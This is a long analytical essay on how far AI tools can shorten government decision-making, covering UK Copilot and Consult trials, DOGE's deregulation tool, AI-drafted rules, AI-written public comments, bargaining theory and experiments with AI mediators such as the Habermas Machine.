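From late September to December 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, to about 20,000 employees in 12 organizations. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6% of a working day, so even a decision that required only office work would be made only about 6% sooner.

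People are poor judges of how much time they save, and the trial had no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions later compared Copilot users with colleagues who didn't have it, and estimated that it saved users 19 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licenses for three months and watched some users do set tasks. They summarized documents faster and better with Copilot, but analyzed spreadsheets more slowly and with more mistakes. On average, people used it about once a day. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made them more productive.

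None of these trials measured how long a decision took. Tests of Consult come closer because the tool does one defined step of the policy process. The UK government's Incubator for AI built it to sort responses to public consultations. In its first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses and found nearly the same themes as officials had. It later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

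The rest of the water review took much longer. The commission in charge accepted evidence for eight weeks and published its final report about three months after that. The government set out its plans for legislation six months later.

The government estimates that Consult could save 75,000 days of analysis a year across roughly 500 consultations. That is about 150 days of staff time per consultation, so a team of ten would finish three working weeks sooner.

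### A plan to remove 100,000 regulations

The most ambitious plan to speed up government with AI came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team Elon Musk led in the Trump administration's first months. The Washington Post obtained a slide deck dated July 1, 2025, that describes the plan. *DOGE Builds AI Tool* (JL, 2025) reprints much of the Post's report.

An AI tool would examine about 200,000 federal regulations and pick out those that no law required. DOGE expected to remove about 100,000 of them by January 20, 2026. Agencies would finish their lists by September 1, then propose the repeals, answer public comments and submit the final texts.

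The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) tried the tool first. The tool recommended keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers reviewed the recommendations and staff made the final choice, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. But the instructions treated elimination as the default, and staff who disagreed had to write down why.

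News reports give the claimed savings in several incompatible forms. The Post describes AI saving 93% of the 3.6 million hours of work it would take to repeal 100,000 regulations. FedScoop describes a cut in the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments, from 36 hours to 2.4. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) puts the time for that many comments at less than half an hour.

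The first two sets of figures probably come from the same estimate. Dividing 3.6 million hours by 100,000 regulations gives 36 hours per regulation, and cutting 36 hours to 2.4 saves 93%. The 36 hours therefore appear to be DOGE's estimate of the labor needed to repeal one regulation. The half hour may be the time the software takes to run.

On either reading, 36 hours is too low for a contested rule. Someone who read 100,000 comments in 36 hours would spend 1.3 seconds on each. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly. The Post reported that it is unclear how DOGE arrived at its figures. The figures are forecasts, and nobody has published a measurement to compare them with.

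DOGE's estimate, if right, would weaken the case for the tool. At 2,000 hours per person per year, 3.6 million hours is a year's work for 1,800 people, and the government has about two million civilian employees. A president who wanted the repeals badly enough could have assigned that many people without AI, although finding 1,800 who understood the rules would have been harder.

The schedule also left little time for the usual procedure. September 1 to January 20 is 141 days, while two 90-day OIRA reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to 240. Many minor rules skip OIRA, but the plan could not have worked for a significant rule even if the analysis had taken no time.

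### What agencies had repealed

According to the slides, by July 2025 the tool had helped HUD make "decisions" on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. A decision to seek a repeal is only the first step in repealing a rule, so this figure measures the speed of one task, not of the whole process. A HUD spokesperson said at the time that the process was far from final. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents whether HUD had rescinded anything on the tool's recommendation, and HUD's public inventory of its AI systems does not list the tool.

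Counts of repeals across the government by January 2026 differ widely. Fox News reports an official total of 646 deregulatory actions in fiscal year 2025. American Action Forum's *2025* (2026) found only 40 final rules in calendar year 2025 that agencies had labeled deregulatory and that had measurable economic effects. The official total apparently includes less formal changes, such as letting airline passengers keep their shoes on at security. Two of the 40 rules, on company ownership reports and nursing home staffing, accounted for $139 billion of the $143 billion in estimated savings.

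These totals can't be compared directly with DOGE's target, because DOGE seems to have counted individual sections, and one final rule can delete dozens. Agencies issued 2,441 regulations of every kind in 2025, and Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deregulation by the numbers* (2026) counts 862 more final rules by the end of April 2026. To reach 100,000, those 3,303 rules would have had to remove about 30 sections each, and most of them were not repeals.

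Repeals sped up in 2026 but stayed far short of the target. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting — or is it?* (2026) counts 59 significant deregulatory rules in the first half of the year, against 28 that added regulation. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration's July agenda aimed for 702 deregulatory actions. The American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) puts the savings so far in fiscal 2026 at about $1.1 trillion, much of it from a single rule.

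That rule is very likely the Environmental Protection Agency's repeal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. American Action Forum had valued the proposed repeal at $800 billion. The agency proposed it in the summer of 2025, received more than half a million comments and finalized it in February 2026. Although the rule was large and bitterly contested, the process took under seven months because the administration had made it a priority.

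### Where the rest stopped

Many repeals were still going through the ordinary process. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) lists 1,437 actions at the proposal stage, 985 at the final stage and 628 completed since the previous agenda. These counts include new rules as well as repeals. Agencies had completed 20 major deregulatory rules and were working on another 74. The planned dates for the rest are unreliable because agencies rarely meet them, according to Holland & Hart's *2026 Deregulatory Agenda* (2026).

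Most of the 100,000 regulations never reached the proposal stage. The White House told the Post that it had not approved any single plan. Agency employees often rebuffed DOGE because they worried about handing over their decisions and doubted that its staff understood technical rules. Musk left in May 2025, and by November the head of the federal personnel office had said that DOGE no longer existed as a central organization.

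A shortage of labor also contributed. One person involved told the Post that "you have to have staff and time to write the deregulatory notices," and that agencies had neither. The White House was tracking agencies' progress on a leaderboard, so leaders wanted the work done. This shortage is some of the best evidence that cognitive labor can be the binding constraint, at least for a government that has just dismissed many of the people who supply it. Language models are good at drafting notices, but a finished notice only gets a repeal to the start of the comment period.

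### Faster reviews and skipped comments

The administration also tried to shorten the procedure itself. In October 2025, OIRA replaced a maximum of 120 days (GW Regulatory Studies Center) with limits of 28 and 14 days. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the memo, the 14-day limit applies to repeals of rules that an agency considers "facially unlawful."

If each of a rule's two reviews took 28 days instead of the recent average of two and a half months, the rule would come out about three months sooner. That would make a 30-month rulemaking about 1.1 times as fast. OIRA got no extra analysts to help it meet the limits, so it has to rely on shorter queues, less scrutiny or informal reviews before the clock starts. Susan Dudley, who once ran OIRA, worries that the limits will reduce analytical rigor, coordination between agencies and accountability.

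Skipping public comment saves more time. The memo told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" rules under the good-cause exception, on the theory that comments on an illegal rule are unnecessary. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) finds that few agencies have done so. It argues that the theory is legally weak because an agency that changes its reading of a law usually still has a choice about what to do next.

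Agencies have used other shortcuts more often. An interim final rule, for example, takes effect immediately, and the public can comment afterward. Hart-Curran and Kranz follow several cases through August 2026.

| Action | How the agency avoided prior comment | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of a limit on showerhead water flow (April 2025) | Cited the president's order | Nobody sued |
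| Later deadlines for methane emissions (July 2025) | Interim final rule | A court dismissed the challenge after a final rule replaced it; opponents sued again |
| Later deadlines for steel mills (July 2025) | Interim final rule | A court dismissed the challenge in July 2026 for the same reason |
| New procedure for immigration appeals (February 2026) | Claimed exceptions for internal procedure and foreign affairs | A court struck down important parts; the government appealed |
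| Commercial fishing in an Atlantic marine monument (April 2026) | Cited the president's proclamation | A lawsuit is pending |

The showerhead repeal was published less than a week after the president's order, so a government can act very fast when it consults no one. But the repeal had little practical effect, because virtually all showerheads already met the repealed standard. The methane and steel cases are more important. The delayed deadlines applied from July, and the agency replaced both interim rules with final ones in December. The courts then found nothing left to correct, so their slowness made the shortcut more effective.

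We can't attribute any of this speed to AI. But removing the procedure made simple repeals that the president wanted almost immediate, which suggests that procedure normally takes up much of the time for such repeals.

The shortcuts sometimes cause delays later. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency delayed emission standards for coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking, because it thought companies could not comply in time. By October it had decided that they could, and it withdrew the delay. In November the president exempted the same plants for two years, calling the deadlines impossible to meet. Hart-Curran and Kranz suggest that an ordinary comment process might have led to one settled decision.

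### Drafting rules with Gemini

The Transportation Department, which would write the truck-brake rule, has gone further than most agencies in planning to draft rules with AI. ProPublica obtained notes of a January 2026 meeting at which the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Google's Gemini should produce a draft rule in no more than 20 minutes. He said the department wanted "good enough", and he wanted rules to go from an idea to a package ready for OIRA in 30 days.

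The month before, more than 100 employees had watched a demonstration. The presenter typed in a topic and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text, the part with legal force. The presenter thought Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule and staff could do the rest.

ProPublica also learned that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished, but it did not name the rule. Agencies don't have to label rules they drafted with AI, so outsiders can't easily tell whether that rule or any other AI-drafted rule has since been published. The 20 minutes and the 30 days therefore remain goals.

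If the department met its goal, analysis and drafting in the hypothetical timetable for the brake rule would take one month instead of 20, and the whole rule would take 29 months instead of 48. But Gemini can't test brakes through a winter. A rule with a well-written preamble and no test data would be easy to challenge in court, and a loss there could use up the 19 months saved.

The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. The losses make AI drafting more useful but leave fewer people to catch mistakes. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

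### The pace of human review

In the essay *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the regulatory policy group Governing for Impact, is skeptical of both the DOGE and the Transportation Department plans. He thinks agencies should move only as fast as their staff can check the work. He advises staff to check most carefully where a mistake would change what a rule requires, and to avoid prompts that contain the answer they want. HUD's instructions, which assumed that rules should be eliminated, sound like an example of what he warns against.

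In the water review, the Consult software took 2 hours and the experts took 22, so people accounted for more than 90% of the time. Even if the software had worked instantly, it would have saved at most two more hours.

Even those 22 hours come to less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have reread everything. Checking so lightly would be risky for a US agency, since a court can strike down a rule because the agency overlooked one significant comment. Ascher suggests that agencies run a model on the comments from an old rule and compare its summary with the one staff wrote at the time. They could also check whether the model found comments they already know to be important. If a model passed such tests reliably, staff could safely check less and save more time.

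The Conference Board's *Can DOGE Use AI for Deregulation?* warns that if an agency lets AI decide which comments are significant, it may have to explain its method, including the prompts, to a judge. The agency may not be able to say how the model reached its answer, and a court could then send the rule back. Using AI internally to find rules that might be worth repealing carries much less legal risk.

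### Why agencies have been slow to use AI

Agencies' use of AI is growing quickly from a low base. GAO counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. By 2026, according to Ascher, agencies reported tools that sort public comments, and the Treasury had one that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. A count of tools doesn't show how much people use them. The British department, for example, had about one use a day.

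Officials told GAO that they had trouble complying with federal requirements, finding technical staff and money, and keeping their own policies up to date. In the UK, a parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated, which makes it harder to give AI the data it needs. Vaintrob lists much the same obstacles in arguing for faster adoption.

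The American cases from 2025 and 2026 show other obstacles that better purchasing rules wouldn't remove. HUD and Transportation employees doubted the results, and some had found real errors. One HUD employee said the tool had misread a law and wrongly reported that a regulation went beyond it. DOGE was also promoting AI while dismissing federal workers, which gave employees little reason to welcome it. Some announcements also exaggerate what is happening. The Transportation Department's general counsel called the department the "point of the spear," but an administration technology official told ProPublica that this was "very much a marketing thing."

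### Comments, objections and lawsuits written by machines

The public can use AI too. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments. People who tried to tell the AI-written comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

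More recently, opponents of a plan to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters in Southern California used an AI-powered campaign service, and the regional air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments against the plan. The agency's board rejected the plan 7 to 5 in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times later reported that when the agency contacted a small number of the supposed commenters, some said they had not written anything. In a case like this, the comments may affect political will more than they add to the agency's workload.

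British homeowners can pay £45 for Objector, a service that searches a planning application for grounds to refuse it, ranks them by likely effect and drafts an objection. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. One planning lawyer told the Guardian in 2025 that he had seen AI-written objections citing appeal decisions that didn't exist. An official has to search for each cited decision before dismissing it.

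Nobody seems to publish a count of AI-written comments and planning objections, or of AI-assisted lawsuits against agencies. The nearest figure comes from the researcher Damien Charlotin, whose public list of court rulings about AI-invented material passed a thousand entries in 2026. Most of those rulings have nothing to do with government rules, and the list leaves out everyone who used AI carefully.

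A large number of public comments need not slow an agency down. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. According to The Conference Board, it traced 7.5 million of them to a single website that generated fake email addresses. The commission still went from proposal to final vote in seven months, because an agency doesn't have to read copies one by one.

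AI removes some of that protection by making each comment different. The staff time needed depends on the number of separate points that deserve an answer. Suppose the proposed brake rule attracts 1,000 such points and staff need an hour to answer each, or 1,000 hours. If an AI system drafts the answers and staff need half an hour to check each one, the total falls to 500 hours. If the truck makers' own AI systems then find 3,000 points worth answering, the total rises to 1,500 hours, which is 50% more than before either side used AI, even though both have become more productive.

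But the number of good points about truck brakes is limited. An agency could use AI to find most of them before publishing the proposal and answer them in the preamble. It could also use it to group thousands of differently worded comments that make the same argument. The agency loses time only if opponents can find new points faster than it can check its answers.

Lawsuits could cancel more of the gain because each one lasts so long. They already add an average of about three months to each of the Forest Service's environmental impact statements. If cheaper legal work doubled the share of statements that opponents challenge, from 12% to 24%, the average delay would rise to nearly six months, and the agency would have to save about three months of analysis to offset the increase. Better analysis might make suits less likely to succeed, but they would still take time.

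### Failures of the tools and waits that would remain

The models in these trials were much weaker than the best models available in December 2026. British Copilot users had models from late 2024, DOGE's tool dates from the first half of 2025, and the Transportation Department's demonstration took place in December 2025. Some of the disappointing results are therefore out of date, but a better model would not have removed every delay.

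| Use of AI | What anyone measured | What a better model could fix | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in UK departments | Minutes saved per day | Poor spreadsheet work; limited usefulness on complex tasks | Managers' approvals; other people's queues |
| Consult | Hours to sort and check responses | Much of the 22 hours of checking | The eight weeks for evidence; ministers' choices |
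| DOGE's tool at HUD | Sections reviewed | Misreadings of the law | Public comment; lawsuits; staff who want to decide for themselves |
| Gemini at the Transportation Department | A demonstration | The missing regulatory text; unreliable facts | Brake tests; OIRA; public comment |

More reliable tools could change the last column somewhat, by persuading staff to hand over more of the work and judges to accept AI summaries of comments. If a model made almost no mistakes on old dockets, checking could go from the slowest part of the job to a formality. But if better software had cut the 24 hours spent sorting and checking the water responses to one hour, it would have saved about three working days.

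## Whether AI can speed up agreement itself

Even if governments wait mainly for consent, getting that consent takes a lot of thinking. Negotiators work out what the other side needs, look for trades and draft text that everyone can sign. If AI could do this well, it might shorten the bargaining as well as the analysis. In the hypothetical timetable for the truck-brake rule, instant analysis cuts the total from 48 months to 28. If the ten months of bargaining disappeared too, the rule would take 18 months, which is 2.7 times as fast as the original timetable.

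How much AI could shorten bargaining depends on why it takes so long. The two sides can often roughly guess the final terms, yet they take months or years to agree on them.

### Deals that both sides would prefer

War is the most destructive way of failing to agree. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why countries fight when fighting badly harms both sides. Both would do better to agree on the war's outcome beforehand and skip the fighting. Fearon shows that such a deal exists under very broad conditions, so a theory of war has to explain why rational leaders fail to reach it.

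A lawsuit over the brake rule raises the same puzzle. Suppose the department wants truck makers to comply within two years, and the truck makers want six. Each side has an even chance of winning in court, so both expect a deadline of four years on average. Each also considers a lawsuit as bad as moving the deadline half a year against it. If neither side minds risk, the department prefers any deadline under four and a half years to a lawsuit, and the truck makers prefer any deadline over three and a half. Any settlement between those figures is better for both.

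Fearon gives two main reasons why rational parties miss such deals. One is private information. The truck makers know what new brakes would cost them, and they have a reason to call the cost ruinous whether or not it is. The department can't rely on what they say, and may have to risk a lawsuit to find out how determined they are. The other reason is that promises can be hard to believe. The truck makers might accept an early deadline if the department promised to leave brakes alone for ten years, but the next secretary could ignore the promise.

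Parties may also fail to agree because what they want seems impossible to divide, such as a throne claimed by two princes. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because the parties can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes, too, depend on whether the parties can trust each other's promises. Two princes could draw lots, for instance, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

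AI could reduce some private information. A model that estimated the cost of new brakes from public data would make it harder for the truck makers to exaggerate that cost. The model would have more trouble estimating how much they are willing to spend fighting the rule, because that depends on decisions inside the companies.

AI might also make some promises easier to trust. Forethought suggests "treaty bots" that could verifiably enforce an agreement between two countries. Its example is a ban on biological weapons, which is very hard to verify even though all major countries would probably prefer that nobody develop them. But verification doesn't help much when a new government can lawfully break a promise. Congress openly ended many of the Inflation Reduction Act's incentives early, for example, and no monitoring system would have prevented it.

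Fast progress in AI may make other promises less believable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one country develops superintelligence. It argues that private information and, especially, weak promises create a significant risk of war. A country that is about to become much stronger than its rivals will struggle to convince them that it won't use that strength against them.

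Fearon's puzzle depends on both sides losing from the fight. In lawmaking, delay leaves the existing law in place, and somebody usually likes it that way. The truck makers save money every month that the brake rule is late, so they may have no reason to settle early unless the department offers them something. A human or AI negotiator could look for an offer they would accept, but the department may not be willing to make any such offer.

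### Waiting for the other side to give in

Governments can put off a decision for a long time even when the delay hurts everyone. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) examines governments that were slow to close budget deficits they knew were unsustainable. After the First World War, parties in France, Germany and Italy agreed that deficits had to shrink but disagreed about whose taxes should rise. The plan that finally worked in France in 1926 was quite similar to one from 1924, so a shortage of analysis is a poor explanation for the two-year delay.

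Alesina and Drazen explain such delays as a war of attrition, an idea from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

Suppose two parties share power and must close a $10 billion budget gap. The voters of whichever party gives in first will pay $8 billion and the other party's voters will pay $2 billion, so a party saves its voters $6 billion by outlasting the other. Until one gives in, each month of delay costs both parties something. Each party knows its own monthly cost but not the other's, which it thinks is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 billion.

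A party should keep waiting as long as the chance that the other gives in during the next moment, multiplied by $6 billion, is greater than the cost of waiting that long. The chance falls over time, because a party that has already held out for months probably doesn't suffer much from delay. If both parties reason this way, the time at which each gives in is

months = 6 × (1/c − 1),

where c is its own monthly cost in billions of dollars. If delay costs Party A $500 million a month, A gives in after six months. If it costs Party B $250 million, B would have held out for 18. By the time A gives in, the delay has cost the two of them $4.5 billion, almost half the gap they were arguing over.

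| Change to the example | When Party A gives in |
|---|---|
| None | After 6 months |
| Both parties know each other's costs | At once |
| The party that gives in pays $6.5 billion instead of $8 billion | After 3 months |
| Both parties pay $5 billion | At once |
| Delay costs everyone twice as much | After 3 months |
| Delay costs everyone half as much | After 12 months |

Better information can end this delay. If A knew from the start that B could outlast it, A would have no reason to wait. An AI system that accurately estimated both parties' costs, and that both parties believed, could save six months without changing what either party wants. Faster drafting would not help, because both parties could already read the final deal on the first day.

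When delay hurts everyone twice as much, as it might in an emergency, A gives in sooner. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) tested the theory on a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, soon after taking office, when one party held a large majority, or when the executive faced fewer constraints. These patterns fit a war of attrition, although a crisis can also persuade people that they were wrong about the facts.

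AI could also lengthen the delay. Alesina and Drazen point out that part of the cost of holding out is lobbying to keep the burden off one's own group. If AI made lobbying cheaper for both sides, both could hold out longer. In the example, halving everyone's costs doubles the delay.

### What an AI broker could add

Alesina and Drazen take the unequal split as given, but in the example both parties would gain by sharing the burden equally and paying $5 billion each immediately. Before the contest starts, A can expect holding out to cost it about $7.1 billion on average, counting its share of the gap and the months of delay, and B can expect to lose about $5.6 billion. But a party that proposes an equal split may look impatient, which gives the other a reason to hold out for more.

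Forethought describes a possible way around this, in which each side sends an AI delegate to negotiate in private. The delegates would report only the final deal and forget everything else, so neither side would weaken its position by revealing what it could accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine a huge workforce of AI "brokers" and "matchmakers" that would find deals nobody had noticed, or that now take too much effort to arrange.

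Private delegates could help A and B, but not every pair of parties. A party that loses less than about $190 million a month from delay can expect to do better by holding out, so it would refuse an equal split. The delegates could offer such a patient party a larger share of the savings, but then every party would have a reason to tell its delegate that it was patient. Having the delegates forget what they were told keeps secrets safe after the talks, but it doesn't stop a party from lying to its delegate at the start. The delegates would need evidence that a party could not easily fake, such as its finances or how it behaved in earlier disputes.

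Better information can even prevent a deal. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could agree now that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Once it is clear who will win, the winner no longer has a reason to sign. Similarly, some legislators may support a formula for distributing money because they can't tell whose districts will lose, and they might oppose it if they had an accurate forecast for each district.

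### The Habermas Machine

For the best-known experiment on AI and agreement, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could debate under ideal conditions.

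Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system chose the drafts with the best predicted rankings across the group. People then ranked those drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to write a new set. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

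The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote a competing statement. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but were not professionals. This comparison also left out the round of criticism and revision.

People's own views moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60, so one person joining the majority adds 40. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly what we would see if one person in 25 had joined the majority. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. But views also converged when the human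 mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the method of mediation may matter more than the use of AI.

Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and participants' views also moved somewhat in a common direction on four of the other eight questions. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Governments probably wait longest for agreement on questions like Brexit, where many people have already chosen a side.

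No law or other outcome depended on what the groups decided, and nobody was there to represent a company or a union. A lobbyist who knew that the machine was designed to find a compromise could write an extreme opinion to pull the result in one direction. Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be ready to contribute in good faith.

In the experiment, the machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. Participants still had to write their opinions, read the drafts and criticize them. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI mediation in general speeds up the mediator's work without reducing the participants'. The paper's approach is to have AI representatives deliberate for people instead.

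Having AI representatives negotiate would save people's time, but it might also make them less likely to change their minds. Tessler and colleagues found that participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly had also moved closer to the other members' original views, which suggests that reading and judging a good compromise helped to persuade them. People who weren't involved in that process might reject the compromise their AI representative reached.

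Critics also question whether a machine should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus, and that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group can endorse a statement as a fair account of its disagreement. This is a reasonable defense of the machine, but it weakens the case that the machine would speed up government, because a minister who receives a fair account of a disagreement still has to decide what to do.

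### A public consultation with real opponents

Many people have built AI tools to help with deliberation, but the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that researchers have done relatively little to test how well they work. Governments have more experience with Polis, an older tool that relies on simpler statistics. People write short comments and vote on each other's, then Polis groups people who vote alike and picks out comments that several groups support. The political philosopher Danielle Allen told Harvard Kennedy School that Taiwan had used Polis very successfully to make difficult political questions less polarized.

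In its best-known case, Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult the public about Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis for fares. Within weeks, people who disagreed about the company had agreed on some points, such as requiring insurance for passengers. But the dispute went on for years. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after the government raised fines for unlicensed transport. It returned two months later by working with licensed rental companies, and in 2019 its drivers were protesting against another new rule.

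The consultation may still have saved time, since the government could begin with proposals that had broad support. But the consultation could not settle how much business the taxi companies would lose. That part of the dispute was between organized groups with a lot at stake, and none had promised to accept the result.

### Bargaining with AI help

Experiments on bargaining come closer to this sort of conflict, because one person's gain can be another's loss. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in an argument over a refund and bad reviews. An AI system played the angry buyer. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one, and the rest had none.

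The AI mediator proposed a trade, such as an apology in return for a corrected review, at 38% of its opportunities, while the untrained human mediators did so at 7%. Sellers also expressed less anger and other negative emotion after the AI mediator spoke. Yet 47% of disputes with an AI mediator ended without a deal, compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. Differences that small could easily be due to chance in an experiment of this size.

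*ProMediate* (2025) found something similar in negotiations between simulated people. Mediators that behaved more intelligently did not consistently produce more consensus, and sometimes consensus fell after an intelligent intervention. One possible reason is that a clever proposal can still require somebody to give up too much.

People may also spoil good proposals. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each person valued the colors differently and kept those values private, so a group could gain by finding the right trades. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on the player's planned moves, and a "delegate" made moves without asking for approval.

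In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate raised this by about eight percentage points, while the advisor made almost no difference, even though the same AI model powered both. Zhu and colleagues think the advisor failed because players often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious trades that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip. The evidence for the delegate is fairly weak, because its advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of help at once.

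Even so, only 19% of players said they would choose the delegate if they played again, while 44% preferred the advisor and 21% wanted no AI. Many who preferred the advisor mentioned keeping control. If people want to approve each move in a game worth a few dollars, legislators will probably want the same when they negotiate a budget.

Some companies have already given up that control for small deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, employees let AI agents buy and sell their real belongings, and the agents made binding deals without asking their owners to approve them. Each owner had the right to sell without anyone else's consent, but a transportation secretary can't trade away a safety rule in the same way.

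*Project Deal* also found that more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. A government that suspects the other side has a better agent may distrust the deal and insist that its own officials check every term, which would take up some of the time the agents had saved.

| Evidence | What people could gain or lose | Was the result binding? | Were organized interests involved? |
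|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Nothing | No | No |
| Hale and Gratch's disputes | A bonus of up to $3 | Within the game | No |
| Zhu and colleagues' trading game | An average bonus of $4.50 | Within the game | No |
| *Project Deal* | Their own belongings | Yes | No |
| Polis in Taiwan | Income and market share | No | Yes |

None of these studies measured how much sooner people reached agreement. The Habermas Machine and the trading game used a fixed number of rounds, and Hale and Gratch reported how many disputes ended in a deal but not how long the deals took. Stronger models may well produce better proposals than these systems did, but in Zhu and colleagues' game, better proposals helped little as long as people were free to ignore them.

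### Changing people's minds

AI could also win consent by persuading people. Forethought cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced participants' confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Such beliefs can be hard to change, so this is good evidence that patient, well-informed answers can correct factual mistakes. But a senator who gives up a position may lose donors or an election, while the participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

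Opponents of a decision can use the same tools. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made AI models more persuasive on political questions tended to make them less accurate. If both sides of the brake dispute used AI to persuade the public, more people might form strong opinions about truck brakes, and the secretary would face more angry voters.

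People may also learn to ignore AI arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in Forethought's paper that people who know AI can argue well for anything may become more stubborn, even against sound arguments. An honest AI adviser would then find it harder to persuade a legislator with the deciding vote.

### Whether people accept decisions made with AI

Making a decision faster helps little if the public rejects the result. Surveys give mixed evidence on whether it would. In a 2021 survey by Spain's IE University, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm, but a large majority of British respondents opposed it. These answers may reflect people's opinions of politicians more than how they would react to a decision that went against them.

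*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. The researchers did not show them anything an AI mediator had written. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants did see an AI mediator's writing, knew that an algorithm had produced it, and often endorsed it. Experience may therefore reduce the reluctance, but people who refuse to take part won't get it. An agreement that leaves out everyone who distrusts AI would also be easy to attack later.

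The failure of a simpler automated system shows how rejection of its results can cause delays. In August 2020, England used an algorithm to set school exam grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had recommended, students protested, and the government abandoned the results four days after publishing them. Universities then had to reconsider students they had just turned away.

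In Australia, the Robodebt scheme automatically calculated debts that welfare recipients supposedly owed. The government began using it widely in 2016, stopped in 2019 after a legal challenge, and then had to repay hundreds of thousands of debts. A royal commission was still investigating in 2023. In both cases people objected mainly to decisions that were wrong or unfair, and might have objected just as much if officials had made them by hand. But automation let the government make many bad decisions before anyone could stop it.

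### What counts as having agreed

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for AI brokers is strongest for deals that never happen because nobody has found them or because arranging them takes too much work. Even they doubt that superintelligence would make treaties much faster. Critics go further and say that some of the slow steps are part of consent. If AI delegates finished a treaty's text in an afternoon, it would still be only a proposal until the people with authority in each country had a chance to understand it and refuse.

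Ratification can take far longer than negotiation. Diplomats completed the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982 and revised its rules on seabed mining in 1994, partly to satisfy the United States. Presidents of both parties have supported it since, but it has never received the two-thirds vote it needs in the Senate. The Paris climate agreement came into force less than 11 months after countries adopted it in December 2015. Both treaties had a finished text, and the difference in speed came from how much each government's own procedures required and how many people at home wanted to stop the treaty.

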